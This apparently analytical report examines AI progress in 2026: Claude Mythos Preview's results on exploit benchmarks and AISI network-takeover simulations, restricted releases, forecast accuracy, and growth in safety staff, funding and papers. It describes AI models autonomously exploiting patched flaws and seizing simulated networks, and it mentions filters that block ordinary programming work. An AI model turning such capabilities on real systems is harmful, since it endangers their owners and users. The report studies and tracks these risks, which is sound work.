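The clearest evidence of a jump comes from tests that appeared after the model did. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which gives a model two hours to attack old software through a flaw that developers have since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded on 15 of 898 flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 157. According to Epoch AI, the test's creators think that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow such an attack, so Mythos Preview exploited at least about a quarter of those.

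ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview took full control of that software in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, said one of Mythos Preview's attacks followed a plan that human experts had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own models on both tests, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

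The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a clear improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, of a kind no model had solved before April 2025. AISI then tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But as the blog post *How good is Mythos?* pointed out, Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. The first full takeover was therefore a smaller advance over earlier models than it might seem.

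AISI then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in none. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely.

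The simulated networks are also easier targets than most real ones because the model starts with access, faces no defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult simulation so far.

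### How an index gives a lead in months

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploitation, into one index. Simply averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken every test, and 10 extra points mean more on a hard test than on an easy one. Epoch AI instead used a form of item response theory, a method from exam design. It gives each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *D* on the same scale, with

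expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

where *k* determines how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable ratings, provided that other models took both tests.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 160 and a *k* of 0.3. A model rated 157 should score about 29 percent, and one rated 165 about 82 percent. Models rated 175 and 180 should both score about 99 percent or more, so the test is of little use for comparing them.

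Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the best ratings since early 2025 and measured each model's lead as the number of months the line would take to reach that model's rating. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different answer. It pooled the public hacking results available in early May and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend, behind GPT-5.5 at 1.36 months. Its best evidence was CyberGym, in which a model must trigger known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, almost exactly on trend. GPT-5.5 also cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget might have preferred it.

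Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for exploitation. The earlier analysis relied on AISI's results for the older version of Mythos Preview and had no scores from ExploitGym or ExploitBench. Epoch AI also suspects that leading models were already close to the highest meaningful score on CyberGym, because the test's instructions aren't clear enough that a model must use only the flaw it was given. But the seven-month figure depends heavily on large gains on a few tests, which is one reason for the wide interval.

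### Finding flaws

No public test of finding flaws in source code is hard enough for the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

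However, a sharp rise in spending could produce the same spike without a better model. A company that searches ten times as much code with the same tool will find more flaws. Glasswing's credits paid for a great deal of searching, and OpenAI added more through a similar effort called Daybreak.

Some evidence also suggests that earlier models were already good at this. The startup AISLE claims that even some small models that anyone can download recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it in a large program.

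Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because security researchers had audited its code heavily and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. Perhaps few flaws were left to find, but that would mean the earlier tools had already found most of them.

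Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it was better at judging which ones were serious and raised fewer false alarms. Its skill at exploitation helps here, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. This saves time for the people who check each report, which matters more as reports increase.

### Eight months of progress in two?

Mythos Preview's general ability alarmed some people more than its hacking did. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* rates models on many kinds of test, using the method described above. Anthropic built its own version, which included unpublished internal tests, and fitted one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones. The recent line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break.

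The highest figure, 4.3 times the old speed, comes from placing the break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview. Some commentators concluded that those two months brought 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. But with the break there, the recent trend line depends on only two models, and Anthropic had few tests hard enough to rate the newer one precisely. The two models' ratings on Anthropic's chart differ by about 8 points, which is closer to six months of progress at the old rate.

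Another objection is that Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models. Epoch AI had not released an official rating for Mythos Preview, as *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted, so outsiders made their own estimates. *How good is Mythos?* put the model only one to two months ahead of the best models from all companies. Ramez Naam argued that Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and had now moved narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Mythos #3* that this comparison was meaningful, but thought the right one was between Claude models, which did show a break in the trend. Both views can be right, since one company can catch up quickly without the whole field speeding up. The trend for the whole field matters more for deciding how soon safeguards must be ready.

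The cause of the jump matters too, because AI that speeds up its own development could keep accelerating. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and credited the gains it could identify to human research. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic kept the details of the research secret.

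Later models stayed fairly close to the old trend. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, only about 1 point above its earlier trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the best rating from any company had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, is less than a month ahead of a line with that slope drawn through the record-setting models. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's September model a rating of 166, also within a month of the line.

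In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rated Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, which would be about three months ahead of the same trend line. But Epoch AI had raised its rating of Claude Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166, so part of Astra's rise probably came from changes to the index. These ratings are weak evidence of a lasting break from the old trend.

### What forecasters had expected

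Forecasts of Cybench scores provide the best record of what people expected from AI hacking. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the best model solved 35 percent of Cybench's 40 tasks when the survey ran, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62 percent, or about 25 tasks, but the result was 82 percent, or about 33. It was the largest miss among the survey's five benchmarks.

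Besides the failure to extrapolate the trend, Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test, because the scores would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were partly about how companies would behave, and companies were less secretive than they expected. AI Futures Project staff, including Kokotajlo, did particularly well on this question compared with other respondents. The median alone doesn't give the probability that respondents assigned to a score of 82 percent, so it isn't enough to determine whether that score meets the one-in-ten rule.

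*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, had described a similar model. In early 2027, its fictional company has an AI that is only slightly worse than the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies, and the company decides not to release it to the public. If Mythos Preview roughly fits that description, it arrived about ten months early. The scenario was right about the danger and the withheld release, but it gave no probability from which to calculate a surprisal.

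AISI had been closely tracking the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete, but the pace of growth still surprised it. In February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster pace. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI therefore could not measure the limit of the model's ability, or tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

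Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but the record does not show that it was a capability surprise. No alignment researcher is known to have put the chance of such a result by April 2026 at 10% or less.

### Restricted access

Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview, counts as a shift in safety work. Cheng and colleagues name the model's skill at building attacks as one of the main reasons for the limited release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the project's plan for AI developers, software companies, security researchers, maintainers of free software and governments to fix flaws before users of the next generation of models could find them. Anthropic also set up a program to verify security professionals, so it could block suspicious requests without cutting off defenders.

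OpenAI had started restricting access before Mythos Preview. Its Trusted Access program required identity checks for access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. Mythos Preview may have encouraged OpenAI to expand this approach.

AISI began adding active defenders to its simulated networks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find flaws. In the United States, a dispute over export controls temporarily took Fable 5 off the market. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model returned with stricter filters, which pass risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and can also flag ordinary programming work. According to Smol AI, François Chollet and others criticized the government's action as opaque. There is too little public evidence to judge whether the suspension reduced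 any risk.

### What the delay achieved

The restrictions on Mythos Preview could only delay the spread of its abilities. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that similar models would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. It took less time than that for companies to sell stronger ones. Mantell and Stewart give these ratings on the hacking index:

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 157 |
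| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 171 |

Companies can filter requests to the models they run themselves, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap between the two in October. Those 6-7 months are a reasonable estimate of how long a restricted release keeps an ability away from criminals.

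Defenders could use the time to find and fix flaws, but a fix does little good until users install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Developers therefore have to both write and deliver fixes faster.

Still, the damage was smaller than the strongest warnings had implied. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI for tasks such as improving fraudulent emails, but that attacks through previously unknown flaws showed no sign yet of increasing. Most criminals don't need new flaws because years-old ones still work. In October, a surge in disclosures of critical flaws led some people to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this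 as the moment when the risks of AI hacking had begun to materialize. But more disclosures do not necessarily mean more attacks, and the surge came partly from defenders searching harder. Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that the extra work was straining the people who respond to attacks, and expected the rise in recorded flaws to take a long time to level off.

Anthropic's restricted release was a proportionate response to the model's skill at exploitation. It took effect before any public release, had small drawbacks compared with the possible damage, and still let defenders use the model. Project Glasswing was less well targeted. Its credits paid for running the model, but the delay in getting Firefox's fixes to users and the strain on responders suggest that people's time and slow updates had become the bottleneck. More of the money should have gone to the maintainers who check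 reports, write fixes and get updates to users.

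## Slower-than-forecast progress, and which forecasting methods did best

Some forecasters overestimated AI progress in the same years. One test in Steinhardt's 2021 contest measured how often a program still recognized small pictures after an attacker had altered them too slightly for a person to notice. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 70.4 percent by June 2022, but it reached 66.6 percent. This error was much smaller than the one on MATH, but the test measured a safety property, and Steinhardt worried that AI's abilities were advancing quickly while its reliability was not.

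Elon Musk's forecast for self-driving cars was too optimistic by a much larger margin. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first small robotaxi service in June 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by prominent people. Four failed, namely that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The fifth, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal, came true. The list is drawn from the most publicized predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, and the verdict on agents is debatable because coding agents were already selling well in 2025.

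People who follow AI closely have also expected the public to react faster than it did. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6 percent.

### Timelines that moved both ways

Some of the shortest published timelines became longer during 2025 and then shorter again. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which two of the AI 2027 scenario's authors expected an even chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence). They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older forecasts used looser definitions.

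| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo changed his forecast most in 2020, the year of GPT-3, when he moved it from about 2050 to 2030. During 2025 he pushed it more than three years later. He cited an argument about how much work would remain after AI did well on benchmarks, and thought a slowdown in the gains from larger models had made him receptive to it. Lifland's reasons for a later forecast included errors in the team's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Greenblatt also lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he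 had thought plausible.

In April 2026 the direction changed and the forecasts moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was new data showing that METR's time horizons were growing faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of what such an AI would need after seeing Opus 4.6, cutting the required time horizon from three years to one.

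The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

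Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a figure that high in November less than a 4 percent chance. That is a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits, so if METR is right, the result was a capability surprise under the one-in-ten rule for a group whose timelines were already short. But METR's estimate is uncertain and hard for outsiders to check, and a forecast that moves by a year or more because of one such report depends heavily on it.

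Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also changed his forecast, from fairly smooth progress to very rapid progress, and now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Changing direction is not a fault in itself, though several newspapers covered AI 2027's later dates as a retreat. Someone who expects to give an event a 40 percent chance next month should already give it 40 percent today, so a good forecaster's revisions should average out to zero. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly. AI 2027 may have the opposite problem, since swings of three years and back suggest that its forecasts put too much weight on each new piece of evidence. Safety teams that plan around its median date would have had to rewrite their plans several times in two years, so they should plan for a wide range of dates.

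### Experts, crowds and simple formulas

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a fairer test of forecasters because its organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the 169 participants had badly underestimated AI progress on four of those questions: MATH, MMLU, olympiad gold and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent.

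Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the four results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because all four results came from better language models, so a forecaster who missed one was likely to miss the rest.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake:

| Question for 2024 | Experts | Superforecasters | Result |
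|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, millions of tons | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their success with AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology in their own field. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

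Participants did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

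Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes, so the tournament doesn't show that either people who fear AI or people who dismiss the danger are better forecasters. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent.

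A much larger study supports the use of crowds and markets in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so a good average record is not enough reason to trust a crowd's forecasts about AI.

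Crowds also differ in who joins them. The AI Digest survey attracted people who already expected rapid progress, and its median forecast in early 2025 for FrontierMath at the end of that year was almost exactly right. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined a panel of forecasters and predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that most of the panel's forecasts were lower. AI passed 32 percent by the end of 2025 and scored 94 percent by September 2026.

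AI systems may soon do much of this work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cautions that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends beyond traditional questions, for example to what would happen if some other event occurred. Governments would need good answers to such questions when choosing between AI policies.

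### Why trend lines fail when training changes

Extending a trend was the best method in the tournament, but it had failed badly on MATH in 2021. A trend line summarizes what past methods achieved and contains no information about a method that developers have not yet used. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises by *b* points a year, and at time *T* developers adopt a new kind of training that adds *c* points a year. Then

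ability before *T* = *a* + *b* · *t*

ability after *T* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · (*t* − *T*)

Data from before *T* can give precise estimates of *a* and *b* but no information about *c*. If *b* is 8 and *c* is 6, the old line is too low by 3 points after six months, which may look like noise. After eighteen months it is too low by 9 points.

Even a forecaster who notices the change cannot be sure it will last. Developers usually spend little on a new method at first, so they can increase spending on it very quickly for a while, but progress may slow again once further increases become expensive. In early 2025, soon after reasoning models appeared, Todd was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

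He also assumed that scores would rise at a steady rate, an error unrelated to new methods. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, so going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another 2 points will guess much too low.

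A complicated model can fail in the same way as a simple trend line if it depends on one wrong number. Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines, discussed in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, assumed that better algorithms would make computing power go about 30 percent further each year. The better estimate was about 200 percent. Over five years, the same hardware becomes about 4 times as effective at the first rate and about 240 times as effective at the second.

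### Scenarios: "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027

A detailed scenario can describe changes that a trend line leaves out. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote a history of the next five years, working forward one year at a time instead of starting with an ending and inventing a path to it. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, later went through it with him. These are some of its main claims:

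| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots learn to write "notes to self", then become agents | 2022–2026 | Right, and roughly on time |
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | About right |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
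| AI propaganda helps split the internet along political lines | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Models become agents by training on games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents came, but by another route |
| The age of the AI assistant begins | 2026 | Right |

The "notes to self" are what people now call chain of thought. Kokotajlo also expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering, which describes reasoning models well. He thought agents would learn their skills from games, but developers used problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead. He attributes some of his success in predicting exact years to luck.

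*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims that the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* made about 2022 to 2024, and found 19 of them completely right. Accuracy fell with time, from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The reviewer spent only about an hour grading, mostly by intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much. The reviewer thought the essay expected too little of AI's capabilities, and that its technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reaches the same conclusion about politics and culture, and argues that these will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

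People read the essay today largely because so much of it came true, so its record has a selection problem. AI 2027 is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could check it, but it is hard to assign a surprisal to. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors had tried to choose the most likely path for the main events but had filled in details they considered unlikely. They gave the particular goals of their fictional AI a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

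The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If a change was predicted to take six months and takes eight, progress is moving at 75 percent of the predicted pace. The report puts the overall pace for 2025 at about 65 percent. The slowest results included SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

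By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had newer data and estimated 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They counted public concern about AI as their biggest error, much like the respondents to the AI Digest survey. China had also not merged its AI projects into one by mid-2026, although it did so in the scenario.

The overall figure depends on which measures go into it. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-center construction, while AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. That was a good criticism, because faster research drives the rest of the scenario. METR's November estimate then put the same measure five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change within a year is at least as much evidence that nobody can measure research speed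 well as it is about the scenario.

AI 2027 still predicted the overall pace better than most forecasters. Scenarios are most useful for finding questions that nobody has thought to ask, such as whether agents would take the form of chatbots that keep notes. They are a poor source of probabilities, because a story with many details will almost certainly get some of them wrong.

### What company insiders knew

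In Todd's comparison of forecasts over the previous 18 months, company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly, even though laboratory staff should have an advantage because they see results first. He suggests assuming that what company leaders expect in 6 months will take 6 to 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict this, since several of the forecasts it marks as failed came from heads of AI companies. This is partly because the ledger and Todd score forecasts differently. If an executive predicts something within 6 months and it takes 15, the ledger counts a failure, while Todd counts a fairly good forecast. Todd's approach is more useful for safety planning, because someone preparing a safeguard needs to know roughly how long they have. But it works only for predictions that eventually come true, and executives have a commercial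 reason to promise fast progress.

Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will be an important test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year. It did expect that by early 2027 AI could perhaps double the speed of research engineering and complete, more often than not, tasks that take a skilled engineer a full work day. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never clearly said how likely it thought the prediction was. Some of Anthropic's statements suggested more than 50 percent, but without a number nobody can calculate how wrong the company was if the prediction fails.

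### Whether experts have adjusted

The expert panel LEAP lets researchers track whether experts learn from their mistakes. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer new questions each month, usually giving a median and a range, and explain their reasoning. Researchers repeat some questions later to see whether the answers have changed.

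*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were for much less progress than AI company leaders were predicting.

Early results suggest that the experts were still too cautious. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. It solved 5 of the 15 problems, but a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved 3 of them, so the advance was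 smaller than the percentages make it look.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP again asked how important AI would be by 2040, a question from its first survey. On the scale, electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10, the maximum. Among participants who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so the two groups now largely agree. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by at most one level.

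The median expert also gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. AI 2027 forecasts comparable AI over two decades earlier. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires an AI to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as human labor. It also requires most panelists to agree, and they might take years to be convinced.

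The forecasts for METR's time horizon are easier to check. The median expert predicted that the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The same experts gave an even chance that AI would reach 8 hours by 2030. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would grow from 3 hours to 8 in about six months, which would be November 2026. METR's estimates at this length are very uncertain, but they would have to be far off for the trend to point to 2030.

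## Whether safety work grew in proportion

Some safety projects began in response to particular jumps, but they could be a small part of the field's work. Judging the response as a whole requires figures for people, money and papers, all of which are rough, partly because people disagree about what counts as safety work.

### People

The most detailed headcount lists organizations that work on AI safety and estimates the staff of each. By its estimates, the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in policy and other non-technical work in 2022, and about 600 and 500 by 2025. If these estimates are accurate, the technical staff grew by 26 percent a year and the non-technical staff by 71 percent.

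The compiler guessed staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and included more organizations in the 2025 version, so some of the growth is only better coverage. That version also assumes that each organization has always had its current staff, which inflates the counts for early years. Its estimate for 2015 was about 50 people, but someone who was there remembered at most 30. The assumption also hides any change in growth after a capability jump, because an organization that tripled in size after ChatGPT is counted at full size from its founding year.

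Company staff are even harder to count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI. Mentat objects that the count does not define safety work.

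The percentage also depends on whom else the companies hire. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles in March and 28 percent of OpenAI's, while research made up 12 and 7 percent. Hiring salespeople lowers a company's safety percentage even if no one is moved off safety, so it would be better to compare safety staff with research staff.

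OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78 percent a year. That is far faster than the growth in technical safety researchers, but many of the new employees do not work on AI capabilities, so the comparison does not show whether capabilities work grew faster than safety work.

### Money

Effective altruists, who provided much of the early funding for AI safety, spent roughly $40 million on it in 2019, by one estimate. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

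Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because several of the figures are targets, and because some funders give to others on the list, so the same dollar can count twice. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its safety grants by November.

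Governments became large funders in 2023. Britain has committed about $159 million to its AI institute and a related research fund, and its research agency ARIA has committed another $74 million. Canada has committed $36.5 million and Australia about $20 million. These announced totals cover different numbers of years, so they can't be added directly to annual grants.

There is no comparable total for company spending on safety, and companies' public promises can be an unreliable substitute. Fortune reported, for example, that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

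Spending on capabilities grew faster than safety funding for most of the period. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train in 2020. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, put the cost of leading training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. If $300 million was typical, the cost had grown by a factor of about 2.3 each year since GPT-3. Philanthropic safety funding grew from $40 million in 2019 to $570 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.6 each year.

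The gap in growth rates may have narrowed in 2026. If the funders on Manifund's list meet their targets, their giving will have grown 3.3-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, from a much larger base.

### Papers

The clearest year-by-year record comes from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified every accepted paper as being about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

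| Year | Safety's share (%) | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.33 | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.71 | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.66 | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 0.96 | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.53 | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.15 | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.07 | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.34 | 999 | 11,979 |

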